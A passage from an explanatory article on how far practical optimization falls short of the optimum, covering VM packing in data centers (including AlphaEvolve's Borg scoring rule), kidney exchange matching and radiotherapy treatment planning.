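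With both steps, the average score on the contest's test routes improved from 0.0633 to 0.0533. Adjusting the travel costs alone improved it only to 0.0571, and the resulting routes moved between large groups of zones 24 to 32 percent more often than the drivers did. The full model's routes made almost the same number of these moves as the drivers. Its score was still more than twice the 2021 winner's, so the model did not capture most of the difference between drivers' routes and computed ones.

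## Packing jobs onto servers in data centers

ORION has about four hours of loading time to improve a van's route, but schedulers in data centers have almost no time. Hadary, Marshall and colleagues (2020) report in *Protean* that Microsoft's system typically picks a server for each new request within 20 milliseconds, without knowing what the next request will be. Companies that run data centers therefore rely on quick scoring rules, which don't produce a bound from which to calculate an optimality gap.

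### Stranded cores and memory

A customer of a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure usually rents a virtual machine (VM). A VM works like a separate computer but shares a physical server with other customers' VMs. Cloud companies also run their own programs this way. Each VM or program, here called a job, needs a certain number of processor cores and a certain amount of memory.

A server that has run out of cores cannot accept another job, even if half of its memory is free. That memory is a stranded resource, because the company has paid for it but cannot use it until a job ends. Cores can be stranded in the same way when memory runs out first.

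Suppose, with invented numbers, that three servers are partly full.

| Server | Free cores | Free memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 24 GB |
| B | 8 | 16 GB |
| C | 8 | 64 GB |

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 8 GB of memory. Under a common rule called best fit, the scheduler chooses the server that would have the least room left. If 4 GB of memory counts as much as one core, the job would leave 4 units of room on server A, 6 on B and 18 on C, so it goes to A. It takes A's last cores and strands 16 GB of memory there.

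The next job needs 8 cores and 64 GB, and fills server C. A third job needs 4 cores and 24 GB. Server B has enough free cores but only 16 GB of free memory, and server A has 16 GB free but no free cores. Together they have 8 free cores and 32 GB, more than the job needs, but neither can run it. If the first job had gone to server B, all three jobs would have fit.

### The rule that AlphaEvolve found

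Google assigns jobs to servers with a system called Borg. For each new job, Borg finds the servers that can run it and scores them. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a program called AlphaEvolve had found a better scoring rule. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to code, automated tests evaluate each version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes.

According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, an early version of the program started from Borg's existing rule and arrived at this one:

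score = −(u + v + u/v + v/u)

Here u is the share of the server's free cores that the job would use, and v is the share of its free memory. Borg's choice favors the server with the highest score but also depends on other objectives. The table shows the rule applied to the first job in the example.

| Server | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | −4.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.88 |

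The terms u/v and v/u add up to 2 when u and v are equal and to more when they differ. They favor servers where the job would use up cores and memory at the same rate, so the rule picks server B and all three jobs fit.

The terms u and v lower the score when a job would take up much of the remaining room. The rule therefore picks the emptier of two equally balanced servers, the opposite of what best fit does. A job that fills a server exactly scores only −4.

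This preference can backfire. Suppose the job that needs 4 cores and 24 GB arrives second instead of third. It would fill server A exactly, but server C scores −2.96 and gets the job. The last job, which needs 8 cores and 64 GB, then fits nowhere, although the three servers have 12 cores and 72 GB free in total. A scheduler that knew all three jobs in advance would have used server A. The rule works well on average for the mix of jobs that Google runs, but it offers no guarantee for any particular sequence.

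DeepMind's researchers scored the candidate rules in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. They then tested the best rule on recent data that the search had not used, to check that it had not merely fitted the old snapshots. It beat the rule Google was using, and Google introduced it on all its servers. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulation. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

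### Why Google chose a short formula

The Google researchers also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error where to place jobs. They preferred the formula because it performed better and because engineers can read it, predict what it will do, and easily correct and deploy it.

The formula ranks only servers that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but cannot overload a server.

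Microsoft's system applies about a hundred rules in a strict order. Hadary and colleagues explain that this lets operators find out why it chose a particular server or why a request failed. A learned policy that combined all these considerations into one number would make those questions much harder to answer.

### What the 0.7 percent is measured against

The baseline is Borg's previous scoring rule, so the 0.7 percent, like ORION's savings, does not measure how far the new rule is from the best possible result.

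The AlphaEvolve figure is also hard to judge from outside, because the white paper gives neither a measurement method nor a margin of error. Jobs and servers change constantly, so engineers cannot measure the effect of a scheduling change just by comparing stranded capacity before and after it. In *LAVA*, a separate Google team, Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024), handled this by splitting groups of servers in half and applying a new scheduling method to only one half, or by estimating statistically what would have happened without it.

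The scheduling rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google Cloud repeats the 0.7 percent figure in a product post, but that is not an independent check. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports newer gains elsewhere, such as a 20 percent cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, but gives no new figure for scheduling.

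Researchers outside these companies can compare packing methods on public data, such as Microsoft's record of 14 days of VM requests. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) uses such records to compare algorithms by the total time they keep servers in use. Results on these data would not show how far Google's rule is from the optimum on Google's own jobs.

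### What companies say a percentage point is worth

Fragmentation is free capacity scattered in pieces too small to use. Hadary and colleagues estimated that reducing it by 1 percent could save Microsoft about $100 million a year, which implies that the servers concerned cost roughly $10 billion a year.

Barbalho, Kovaleski and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions*, put the value of one percent at hundreds of millions of dollars. They cite the 2020 paper, which gives the lower figure. Azure had grown in the meantime, so the higher figure may be right, but neither paper shows the calculation behind its figure.

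Microsoft tracks packing density, the share of cores in use by VMs on servers running at least one VM. Barbalho and colleagues cite a typical value of 80 to 90 percent. Perfect packing could therefore raise density by at most 10 to 20 percentage points, and the achievable gain is smaller because jobs come and go and customers need room to expand.

Microsoft also gives up some packing quality on purpose. To save time, its software considers only the 8 to 16 most suitable clusters of about a thousand servers each, although a zone may have over a hundred clusters. It rounds the best-fit score into a few broad levels so that lower-ranked rules can still affect the choice, then picks at random among the best servers. Several copies of the software work in parallel, each using slightly outdated information about which servers are free. Hadary and colleagues call this a slight compromise on quality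 that lets the system handle up to 2,000 requests per second.

Ling and colleagues at Google express the value in capacity instead of dollars. They equate cutting stranding by one percentage point with 1 percent of capacity. They say that one more percentage point of completely empty servers can be worth the same, if Google uses them to run large VMs, moves them to another group or switches them to a low-power mode.

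### Packing by how long jobs will last

A scheduler can also waste capacity by mixing short and long jobs. Suppose each server holds four VMs of equal size, and four groups of VMs arrive one after another, each with three one-hour VMs and one month-long VM. A scheduler that ignores how long VMs run puts each group on its own server. After an hour, four servers are running one VM each, and unless new jobs fill the gaps, they stay three quarters empty for a month. If the scheduler had put the four long VMs on one server, the other three would have been empty after an hour.

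Customers do not say how long they will keep a VM, so Microsoft predicts it. Barbalho and colleagues compared schedulers with an ideal one that knows every arrival and departure in advance. In the worst case, any scheduler without predictions does worse than the ideal one by a factor that grows in proportion to the ratio between the longest and shortest lifetimes. With reasonably accurate predictions, their algorithm's worst-case factor grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. Extra computing would not close the gap to the ideal scheduler, because the gap comes from missing information.

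In simulations with perfect lifetime predictions, packing by lifetime beat Microsoft's earlier method by 3 to 5 percent. Real predictions are often wrong, so Microsoft deployed a simpler algorithm that is less sensitive to errors. Ling and colleagues put its gain in production at 2 percent.

Errors accumulate because a single long-lived VM can keep a server occupied. Ling and colleagues calculate that if the model misclassifies a long-lived VM as short-lived 1 percent of the time, a server that has received 70 supposedly short-lived VMs is more likely than not to hold a long-lived one. They therefore update the predictions while the VMs run. One kind of VM has an expected lifetime of 0.2 days when it starts, but if it has already run for a day, it is expected to run for another four.

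In simulations of 24 groups of Google servers over seven weeks, updating the predictions raised the share of empty servers by 6.1 percentage points over Google's existing scheduler. A version of Microsoft's method that did not update them raised it by 5.0 points. With perfect predictions, the gains were 9.5 and 7.5 points, so the updating method would gain another 3.4 points, about three times its 1.1-point lead over the other method.

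In production, the updating method increased empty servers by 4 points across Google for one family of VMs. In one test group, it also reduced stranded cores by 3 percent and stranded memory by 2 percent. The margins of error are wide, and the 95 percent interval for cores runs from 0.49 to 5.5 percent. Ling and colleagues appear to report these reductions as percentage points of capacity. If they mean percentages of the stranded amount, the gain is much smaller.

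This study also reports something close to a true optimality gap. Ling and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the number of empty servers by adding up all the free cores and memory in a group, as if the scheduler could gather them into whole servers. In simulation, their method came very close to this limit when it had perfect predictions, started with empty servers and put packing ahead of every other goal.

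Google's Borg scheduler ranks packing below goals such as spreading a program's tasks so that one failure does not stop them all. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from protecting reliability, and some from prediction errors.

### What 0.7 percent of servers is worth

Suppose a large cloud company spends $100 billion on servers in 2026, a round number rather than any company's reported budget. If better packing frees 0.7 percent of capacity, the company can do the same work with 0.7 percent fewer servers. Its purchases for growth and replacement fall by the same share, which saves $700 million a year. The table shows how the saving changes with the assumption.

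| Yearly spending on servers | Value of 0.1% | Value of 0.7% | Value of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $70 million | $100 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $350 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $700 million | $1 billion |

The savings estimate should count only spending on servers that the rule can pack better. AlphaEvolve's formula scores cores and memory, but on many servers built for AI the scarce resource is a specialized chip. If $60 billion of the $100 billion goes to such servers, the saving falls to $280 million. Better packing also reduces spending on servers only if the company would otherwise have bought more. In a data center with spare capacity, it may save little beyond some electricity.

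Packing rules also assume that each job will use everything it requests. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), users request more than they need in over 90 percent of cases, and in some cases up to 98 percent of what they request is wasted. A server can therefore be perfectly packed and still mostly idle. Google lets some types of VM share capacity that others have requested but are not using, which a packing rule would count as occupied.

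## Kidney exchange, where the gap is counted in transplants

In the cases so far, a plan slightly worse than the best one wastes money, fuel or computer capacity, but in a kidney exchange program it can leave a patient without a transplant. These programs let people with kidney failure exchange donors when someone they know is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. About 40 percent of living donors are incompatible with the person they want to help, according to the survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025).

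### Pairs, cycles and chains

Compatibility depends first on blood type. A type O kidney suits patients of every blood type, but type O patients can accept only type O kidneys. The patient must also have no antibodies against the donor's tissue type. Highly sensitized patients have antibodies against most donors, so they are the hardest to match.

A patient and donor who join a program together are called a pair. At regular intervals the program holds a matching run, in which software lists the possible transplants between pairs and selects some of them. In a cycle, each pair's donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first patient.

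Hospitals usually perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out after their own partner had received a kidney, and no contract can force anyone to donate. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm (2007), in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets*, estimate that a cycle of three transplants takes 9 to 18 doctors, about 12 nurses and almost 6 operating rooms. Programs therefore cap the length of cycles. According to *IP Solutions for International Kidney Exchange Programmes* (2019), the cap was two transplants in France, three in the UK and Spain, and four in the Netherlands.

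Some people donate a kidney without a particular patient in mind. Such a donor starts a chain by giving to the patient of one pair, whose donor gives to the next pair, and so on. The last donor gives to someone on the waiting list or waits to start another chain. Each pair's patient receives a kidney before the pair's donor gives one, so the operations can happen months apart. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that chains came to account for about 90 percent of transplants at the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the largest U.S. exchange platform. Most of these chains had four or five transplants.

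### Choosing which cycles to use

The cycle formulation has one yes-or-no variable for each cycle within the cap:

maximize the sum of w_c · x_c over all cycles c,

subject to: for every pair v, the sum of x_c over the cycles that contain v is at most 1, and every x_c is 0 or 1.

Here x_c is 1 if the program uses cycle c, and w_c is the number of transplants in the cycle, or a weighted score if some transplants count for more. Chains can be modeled the same way. The model resembles the one for airline crews, except that every flight needs a crew while a pair may go unmatched.

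Suppose a program has three pairs, P, Q and R, and limits cycles to three pairs. P's donor can give to Q's patient, Q's donor can give to the patient of either P or R, and R's donor can give to P's patient. P and Q can swap, which makes two transplants, or all three pairs can form a cycle, which makes three. A greedy program that accepts the first swap it finds matches P and Q. This leaves no donor for R's patient, so the program can't add another transplant and ends with two instead of the optimal three.

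Abraham and colleagues give an example with five pairs. Pairs 1 and 2 can swap, as can 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, and one long cycle runs through all five. If cycles are capped at two pairs, a greedy program that starts with pairs 2 and 3 gets two transplants, while the optimum uses the other two swaps and gets four. Without a cap, the long cycle gives five.

The linear program that a solver uses for its bound can overstate how many transplants are possible. If any two of three pairs can swap but exchanges are capped at two pairs, the linear program uses half of each swap and counts three transplants, when only two can happen. This is rare in realistic pools. Barkel and colleagues found that, when every transplant counted equally, the bound from the strongest formulations was on average only 0.09 transplants above the optimum.

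### Proven optima for national pools

Fast algorithms can always find the optimum when the cap is two, but the problem is NP-hard when the cap is three or more, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Abraham and colleagues still insisted on exact answers, because "any loss of optimality could lead to unnecessary patient deaths".

Memory was the first obstacle. A pool of 5,000 pairs can have 400 million cycles of two or three transplants. On a computer with 1 gigabyte of memory, CPLEX could not hold the full model for any of ten simulated pools of 1,000 pairs, and it failed on five of ten pools of 900. The researchers used column generation, as airlines do for crew pairings, to add a cycle to the model only when it could improve the selection.

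Proving that no useful cycle was missing took a long time, so the program used a shortcut. Without a cap on cycle length, the problem can be solved exactly even for very large pools, and its answer is an upper bound on the capped problem. The two answers almost always agree when the cap is three. The program can stop as soon as it finds a selection that reaches the bound. With this shortcut, the program solved pools of 10,000 pairs in about the time it otherwise needed for 6,000. The Alliance for Paired Donation, a U.S. exchange, adopted the program in December 2006 and ran it every two weeks.

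Barkel and colleagues compared 49 current methods on 4,320 simulated problems designed to resemble the UK's kidney exchange. The pools had 50 to 1,000 pairs, the caps on cycle length ranged from three to six, and each run had a one-hour limit. When all transplants counted equally, the best method solved 2,152 of 2,160 problems to proven optimality, in 24 seconds on average. Problems with weighted transplants were harder, and the best method solved 82 percent of them. They conclude that existing methods are probably sufficient for the pools of today's exchange programs.

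The UK's National Health Service uses integer programming for its national matching, according to *Kidney Exchange* (2025), but theorists are still looking for algorithms with faster guaranteed running times. *A Faster Deterministic Algorithm for Kidney Exchange via Representative Set* (Tian and Xiao, 2026) lowered the worst-case growth in running time for each additional transplant from a factor of about 14 to about 7. For 100 transplants that is still more than 10^83 steps, so the guarantee has little bearing on real runs. *Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints* (2016) tested two fast approximate algorithms on simulated pools, found their results very close to the optimum, and concluded that such solutions are satisfactory in practice.

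### One percent of a matching run

Whether a near-optimal solution is good enough depends on the size of the run. Transplants come in whole numbers, so if the upper bound is 60.6, a program can achieve at most 60. If all transplants count equally, a gap tolerance of 1 percent therefore loses no transplants in a run of fewer than 100. At 100, the solver may stop with a bound of 101, and a plan with 101 transplants may exist. In a simulated pool of 10,000 pairs, where more than 5,400 patients get a kidney, 1 percent is more than 50 patients.

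Weighted runs lose this protection, because the total no longer moves in steps of one transplant. Barkel and colleagues found that one program returned selections less than 0.01 percent worse than the best known on 14 weighted problems. The solver it used has a default tolerance of 0.01 percent, which may explain the difference.

A patient left unmatched in one run may still get a kidney in the next, two weeks or a few months later. The loss is then a longer wait on dialysis, and it becomes permanent only if the patient grows too ill for a transplant or leaves the program. Making the largest possible match today can even reduce the number of transplants over several years, for example by using a type O donor for a patient who could have accepted many other donors. In 2024 work on Canada's program, described in the survey, Carvalho and colleagues gave each kind of pair and donor a value for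 future runs and subtracted that value from the objective. In their simulations, this produced more transplants, shorter waits and fairer results than making each match as large as possible.

### Programs with several goals in order

Most programs have goals beyond the number of transplants, and many rank them. Spain's program first maximizes the number of transplants. Keeping that number fixed, it then maximizes the number of separate cycles and chains, which makes them shorter. Its third goal is to have as many spare links as possible, meaning transplants that could replace a failed one within the same cycle or chain. Its fourth is to maximize the total score of the individual transplants.

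The UK's goals include back-arcs, which are extra donor-patient matches that make a two-way swap possible within a three-way cycle. The cycle of P, Q and R has one because Q's donor can also give to P's patient. If R's patient falls ill, P and Q can still swap.

If the solver stops early on the first goal, the later steps start from too few transplants. If time runs out before the later steps begin, the choice among equally large selections depends on the solver's internal workings, and the program may end up with long cycles and no spare links.

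Some researchers combine the goals in a single weighted objective. Klimentova and colleagues got better results this way than by solving for two goals in sequence, but the gap tolerance then has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a transplant scores 1,000 points and a back-arc scores 1, and the best selection has 40 transplants and 12 back-arcs, for a score of 40,012. A tolerance of 0.01 percent lets the solver stop 4 points short, which could mean losing four back-arcs. At 0.1 percent, it could return a selection with no back-arcs, though still with 40 transplants.

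Several selections can be tied even when the gap is zero on every goal, and the choice between them decides who gets a kidney. According to Barkel and colleagues, a 2025 study by Demeulemeester and colleagues found that a solver does not return all the tied selections with equal probability. Electricity markets have the same problem, since the choice between near-equal schedules affects power plants.

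Programs may also accept fewer transplants in return for better ones. Researchers tested changing the Dutch program's first goal from the number of transplants to quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. They estimated that the change would mean at most one fewer transplant a year and would raise the patients' total QALYs significantly.

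### What one more transplant is worth

A transplant roughly doubles the life expectancy of a patient with kidney failure. In 2014, Medicare, the U.S. public insurer that covers nearly all such patients, paid $87,638 a year for each dialysis patient and $32,586 a year for each patient after a transplant. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a transplant saves a total of about $270,000 per Medicare patient.

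They value a living-donor transplant at $1.1 million, using a 2016 cost-benefit analysis that values each QALY at $200,000. At $100,000 per QALY, the value falls to $660,000. The $440,000 difference implies that a transplant adds about 4.4 QALYs.

U.S. exchanges arrange roughly 800 transplants a year. If every matching run fell 1 percent short and no patient who missed a match was matched in a later run, the country would lose 8 transplants, worth about $9 million and 35 QALYs. That is a large loss for the patients concerned, but it is an upper estimate, and programs that solve their runs exactly avoid it.

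### Matches that fail before surgery

In the UK, only about 69 percent of the transplants selected from 2019 to 2023 went ahead, according to figures that Barkel and colleagues cite. At that rate, a run that selects 100 transplants loses about 31 of them, while a 1 percent gap might lose one. Transplants don't go ahead when a patient or donor falls ill, or when a final laboratory test shows that the patient's blood reacts against the donor's cells.

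One failure can stop a whole cycle. Suppose each planned transplant has an 80 percent chance of being possible, independently of the others, and hospitals cannot repair a broken cycle. A two-way cycle then goes ahead 64 percent of the time and a three-way cycle 51 percent. The table uses invented numbers to compare two selections from the same pool.

| Selection | Planned transplants | Expected transplants |
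|---|---|---|
| 33 three-way cycles | 99 | 51 |
| 48 two-way cycles | 96 | 61 |

The second selection has 3 percent fewer planned transplants than the optimum, so a solver that maximizes planned transplants would not choose it, even though it leads to about ten more actual transplants.

A program can correct this by setting w_c to the expected number of transplants, which is 1.28 for a two-way cycle and 1.54 for a three-way one. A solver can then find the exact optimum of this better objective. Chains do well because the transplants before a failure can still take place. A chain of four is expected to yield 2.36 transplants, compared with 1.64 for a cycle of four.

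Planning for failures should therefore gain more than closing the gap, especially since solvers already close it in most runs. How much more is less certain, because programs find it hard to estimate the chance that a particular transplant will fail. Maximizing the expected number of transplants can also leave out highly sensitized patients, so one group of researchers extended the method to several runs, which improved those patients' chances.

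Two simulation studies disagreed about chains in which the last donor waits for the next run. One found that these chains reduced the number of transplants because waiting donors might back out, while the other found an increase. Experience has since favored chains. Agarwal and colleagues report that donors rarely back out, and *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation* estimates that chains with operations on different days increased exchange transplants by more than 10 percent.

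Simpler measures don't require probabilities. Spare links have increased the number of transplants that proceed in practice. Another proposal is to test some promising matches in the laboratory before the run, so that the solver can exclude any that are not possible.

### Small pools and withheld pairs

Abraham and colleagues simulated ten random pools at each of several sizes. The table shows the average number of patients who could get a kidney.

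| Pairs in the pool | Two-way cycles only | Cycles of any length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 535 | 561 |
| 10,000 | 5,470 | 5,590 |

With two-way cycles, ten separate pools of 100 pairs would produce 400 transplants, while a single pool of 1,000 pairs would produce 535. No solver can recover the missing 135 transplants while the pools stay separate. Longer cycles help small pools most, though *Efficient Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2007) found that most of that benefit comes from allowing three-way cycles.

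The U.S. market is fragmented. Agarwal and colleagues examined all U.S. exchange transplants from 2008 to 2014 and found that hospitals arranged 62 percent of them internally, outside the three national platforms. Hospitals also tend to keep the pairs that are easiest to match.

Some pairs have a type A patient and a type O donor who are incompatible only because of the patient's antibodies. The donor's kidney could go to a type O patient, and type O patients struggle to find donors. In a simplified model with only types A and O, each such pair adds two transplants to a large pool, one for its own patient and one for an otherwise unmatched type O patient with a type A donor.

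A hospital with two of these pairs can swap them internally and be sure of two transplants. If it sends both to a platform, each patient has about an 80 percent chance of a match, so the hospital expects only 1.6 transplants for its own patients and serves them best by keeping the pairs. Sending both would produce four transplants nationwide in the simplified model and just under three in a more realistic one.

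In exchanges within hospitals, 22.8 percent of type O donors gave to patients of other blood types, compared with 6.5 percent at the National Kidney Registry (NKR). Costs also keep hospitals away from the platforms. The NKR charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and participating adds testing and administration.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a better-organized market would add 240 to 500 transplants a year, or 30 to 63 percent. This is 30 to 60 times the 8 transplants lost to a 1 percent gap, though the estimate depends on a model of how platforms turn pairs into transplants. Agarwal and colleagues propose rewarding hospitals for the number of transplants each pair makes possible, rather than for its chance of being matched. They also suggest subsidies or a requirement to participate, and calculate that two or three national platforms could operate in the country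 at close to full efficiency.

### New programs in 2025 and 2026

Germany, which had allowed living donation only between people with a close personal bond, voted in March 2026 to permit exchanges between incompatible pairs. According to *Was sich bei der Lebend-Nierenspende ändert* (2026), from the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk, the law also permits anonymous donation and cycles of more than two pairs. The rules for exchanges will take effect in about three years, to leave time to set up the organization.

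Transplant centers will decide which pairs to accept and send their data to a central office, according to Haufe's *Lebendorganspende*. If all exchanges go through that office, Germany will avoid splitting its patients among competing platforms. The size of the pool will also depend on how the law defines an incompatible pair. The draft counted only immunological reasons, and the German Transplantation Society and the German Medical Association asked parliament to include other medical reasons, such as anatomy, at a hearing summarized in the Bundestag's *Experten sehen im Gesetz über Lebendorganspenden eine wichtige* (2026).

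One candidate to run the office is Eurotransplant, a Dutch foundation that already allocates organs from deceased donors in Germany and several other European countries. Its involvement might make it easier to exchange kidneys across borders later. Countries would still have to agree on common rules, since a cycle allowed under the Dutch cap of four could exceed the French cap. *IP Solutions for International Kidney Exchange Programmes* models how two countries with different caps and goals could match their patients jointly.

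In the United States, the NKR offers vouchers that let the two halves of an exchange happen at different times. CBS News' *Colorado transplant program offers new hope through national kidney voucher system* describes a woman who gave a kidney to a stranger in return for priority for her husband, who later received a compatible one. Since November 2025, the NKR and Donate Life America, which runs a national register of organ donors, have also let people who register sign up as living kidney donors. Donate Life America (2026) announced the first resulting donation in June. Each donor without a patient of their own can start a chain, so one new volunteer may lead to several transplants.

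## Radiotherapy planning, where the gap is counted in dose

Unlike a patient left unmatched by a kidney exchange, a patient with a weak radiotherapy plan usually still gets an effective treatment. But the plan exposes the healthy organs around the tumor to more radiation than necessary. Depending on the organ, the extra dose may do no noticeable harm or may raise the patient's risk of lasting injury by several percentage points.

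### From a prescribed dose to beam intensities

A doctor outlines the tumor and the nearby organs on a scan, then adds a margin around the tumor because the patient never lies in exactly the same position twice. The doctor prescribes a dose, in gray (Gy), for this enlarged region, called the target, and sets dose limits for the organs. Software then works backward from these doses to the beams that would produce them, a process called inverse planning.

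In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), the treatment machine can vary the intensity across each beam. The software divides the beams into narrow beamlets and the body into small cubes called voxels. The dose in voxel i is

d_i = sum of A_ij · x_j over all beamlets j,

where x_j is the intensity of beamlet j, which cannot be negative, and A_ij is the dose that the beamlet delivers to the voxel at an intensity of 1.

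van Haveren, Ogryczak and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and fuzzy multi-objective radiotherapy treatment plan generation*, planned treatments for 15 patients with head and neck cancer, using about 10,000 beamlets and 100,000 voxels. The prescribed dose was 46 Gy. No part of the target could receive more than 48.3 Gy, and no part of the spinal cord more than 38 Gy. Within these limits, the first objective was to lower this average over the M voxels of the target:

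(1/M) · sum of exp(−0.82 · (d_i − 46)).

The average equals 1 if every voxel receives exactly 46 Gy. The researchers considered 0.4 sufficient, which an even dose of about 47.1 Gy achieves. A voxel that is 5 Gy short counts 60 times as much as one at 46 Gy, so if 1 percent of the target were that cold, those voxels alone would add 0.6 to the average and the plan would miss the goal.

### Which parts have a proven optimum

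This average is convex, as are the mean and maximum dose to an organ, so an equal mix of two plans never scores worse than the average of their scores. A convex problem has no local optimum worse than the global one, so for fixed beam directions a solver can find the best intensities and prove they are optimal.

Many clinical limits are not convex. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York allows at most 37 percent of the healthy lung to receive 20 Gy or more, according to *Deep Learning 3D Dose Prediction for Conventional Lung IMRT* (2021). Suppose one plan gives 40 Gy to 37 percent of the lung, all on the left, and 5 Gy to the rest, while another does the same on the right. Both plans meet the limit, but their average gives 22.5 Gy to 74 percent of the lung and breaks it. An exact model needs a yes-or-no variable for each lung voxel to indicate whether it may reach 20 Gy.

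Choosing beam directions is also a mixed-integer problem, with about 1.5 billion ways to choose 7 directions out of 72. In *Two Effective Heuristics for Beam Angle Optimization in Radiation Therapy*, Yarmand and Craft (2013) tested two ways to speed up the search. One allows only one or a few beams from any group of neighboring directions. The other removes directions that contribute little when the plan can use all of them at once. Both shortened the computation considerably and still gave high-quality plans. But unlike the cutting planes in a standard solver, these rules can exclude the optimum, so a proof of optimality covers only the plans that remain.

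The best plan that uses every beam direction is impractical to deliver, but it bounds how good any plan with fewer directions can be, because removing directions can't improve the best plan. *Guaranteed epsilon-optimal treatment plans with minimum number of beams* (2013) looks for the fewest beams that keep a plan within a chosen distance ε of the best.

Finally, the machine has to build up the calculated intensities from a series of openings, called apertures, which it forms with movable metal leaves. In arc therapy it does this while rotating around the patient. Choosing apertures is again a non-convex problem, so clinics often plan in two steps. *Fully automated VMAT treatment planning for advanced-stage NSCLC patients* describes how software at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam first calculates an ideal plan with 23 evenly spaced beams, and a commercial program then builds a deliverable arc plan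 that closely imitates it. Using more than 23 beams took longer and did not improve the plans.

van Haveren and colleagues left out the conversion to apertures so that it would not bias their comparison of methods, which means their results describe ideal plans. An earlier Erasmus study that they cite gives an indirect check on the loss. Doctors treating head and neck cancer chose the automatic plan over a manual one in 97 percent of cases. Whatever the conversion cost, the automatic plans kept enough of their advantage for doctors to prefer them.

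PortPy's *First open-source radiation treatment planning system in Python* provides global optima that researchers can use to measure the loss from a heuristic. They cover beam directions, dose-volume limits and arc therapy, and are calculated by mixed-integer programming on lower-resolution data. These optima are exact for the coarser problem, so a plan's distance from the optimum at full resolution may differ. Newer methods use the same test data. *Quantum-Inspired Hamiltonian Descent for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning* (2026), for example, tests an optimizer on PortPy's cases and on another public collection.

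### Ranked goals and a 3 percent allowance

Doctors usually have many goals for one patient. Erasmus ranks them in a wish-list that is the same for every patient with the same type of tumor. For head and neck cancer, covering the target comes first, followed by lowering the mean dose to each type of salivary gland to 39 Gy, where the risk of damage is about 50 percent. Goals for the mouth, spinal cord, larynx and other organs come next, and near the end is a much stricter goal of 10 Gy for the salivary glands.

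The software optimizes one goal at a time and turns each result into a constraint for the goals that follow. If it can reach a goal, it may stop there without looking for the best possible value. If it can't, it finds the lowest achievable value and then relaxes it by 3 percent:

f_k(x) ≤ 1.03 · f_k*,

where f_k measures goal k and f_k* is its lowest achievable value. Kidney exchange programs that rank their goals typically hold the first result exactly.

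Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal for a gland is 20 Gy but the lowest dose any plan can achieve is 25 Gy. The software then allows 3% more, or 25.75 Gy. If the limit were 25 Gy, almost every beamlet that affects the gland would be fixed, and the mouth might receive 44 Gy. The extra 0.75 Gy lets the software redirect some of those beamlets, which might lower the mouth's dose to 40 Gy.

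Clark, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *IMRT treatment planning for prostate cancer using prioritized prescription optimization*, called this allowance "slip" and kept it clinically negligible. Using data from 10 patients, they obtained good plans without adjusting the settings for each one. Allowing a small slip, especially in how uniform the target dose had to be, often lowered the dose to healthy tissue.

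A fixed allowance doesn't suit every patient. Van Haveren and colleagues report that 3 percent generally gives satisfactory results but can move the plan from one steep trade-off to another, and that nobody can predict its effect on later goals. They therefore tested a method that optimizes all the goals at once and accepts a small loss on a higher-priority goal for a large gain on a lower-priority one. In one patient, this cut the predicted risk of damage to a salivary gland by 12.9 percentage points, although the median difference for that gland was close to zero.

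Both methods produce Pareto-optimal plans, in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. The 12.9 points came from choosing a different balance between goals, so solving the original sequence more precisely would not have produced them. The single optimization was also faster, taking 9.5 minutes on average instead of 209 minutes for a sequence of about 28 optimizations.

### How much plans vary between planners

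Most planners have traditionally adjusted the software's settings by trial and error until the plan looks acceptable. They can't tell how much better the plan could be, so the result depends on their skill and the time they have.

In the 2019 International Planning Competition, planners around the world made plans for the same lung cancer patient. The scores of the 287 qualified plans ranged from 38.61 to 97.99, according to *A Special Report on 2019 International Planning Competition*. Planners from departments that treat more than 2,000 patients a year averaged 89.76, the highest of any department size. An earlier study by Nelms and colleagues, which *Initial evaluation of automated treatment planning software* summarizes, gave different institutions the same scan with the organs already outlined. Plan quality varied substantially. Neither the software nor the treatment technique readily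 explained the differences, which Nelms and colleagues attributed to planning skill.

Better software can narrow the differences in plan quality between planners. *A study on inter‐planner plan quality variability*, by Lee, Wieczorek and colleagues, compared a senior, a junior and a novice planner on single brain lesions. Working manually, the senior planner beat the plans the clinic had used, the junior planner matched them, and the novice did worse. With an optimizer, all three matched or beat the clinic's plans and worked faster.

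### Avoidable risk in the RTOG 0126 trial

A score doesn't show whether patients were harmed. In *Quantifying Unnecessary Normal Tissue Complication Risks due to Suboptimal Planning* (2015), Moore, Schmidt and colleagues estimated the harm using RTOG 0126, a trial of radiation doses for prostate cancer that enrolled 1,532 patients at 88 institutions. They studied the rectum, which lies right behind the prostate, in 219 patients who had received IMRT at the higher dose of 79.2 Gy.

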